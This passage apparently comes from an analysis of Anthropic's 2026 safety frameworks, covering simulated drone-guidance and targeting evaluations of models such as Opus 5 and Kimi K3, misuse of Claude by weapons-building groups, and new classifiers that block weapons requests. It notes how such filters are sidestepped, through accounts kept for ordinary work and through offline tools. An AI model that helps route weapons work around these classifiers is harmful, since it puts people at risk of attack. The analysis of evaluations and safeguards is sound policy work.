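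The drone result is the most interesting for framework design. Anthropic had ranked Opus 5 below the Mythos models in cyber attacks, and it did worse than them at locating photographs, but it was the best at guiding a drone. A company that restricts models based only on their hacking ability could therefore sell the model that is best at programming weapons to the general public. New categories of harm need their own tests, even when a developer already knows roughly which of its models is strongest.

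Anthropic acknowledges that the drones, and some of the data in other tests, were simulated. It also did not measure uplift, so the results do not show how much further a real group would get with a model than without one. No model consistently solved the settings with camouflage, decoys or an evading driver. However, the models had a fixed number of attempts and no help from engineers, and a real weapons team would have more resources.

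In this case Anthropic found people building weapons first. This reversed the order in the frameworks, where a developer imagines a threat, writes a test, and then adds safeguards when a model does well on it. Anthropic writes that it does not need the simulations to argue that the threat is real, because it has already seen the misuse, and that it uses them to track how fast models are improving.

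Anthropic also introduced classifiers that detect and block requests about weapons development and powerful explosives. It says it did so "after identifying misuse of Claude in this domain". Of its 2026 changes, this is the one it most directly attributes to real cases. The new category has tests and filters, but Anthropic did not announce a capability threshold at which it must hold a model back.

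The company expects the classifiers to make mistakes because much of the same engineering has civilian uses. Reviewing requests one by one would also miss a lot. Anthropic connected nine accounts to a Russian team building a drone swarm, and the team had used eight of them only for ordinary freelance work.

The classifiers also apply only to Anthropic's models. The Yemeni cell had already built simulation tools that work offline without Claude. A Chinese researcher who used Claude to write software for attacking air defences was also running another model on an internal network. In a simpler drone test, which required dropping a load within five metres of a slowly moving target, Kimi K3 succeeded on 53 percent of flights and Opus 5 on 76 percent.
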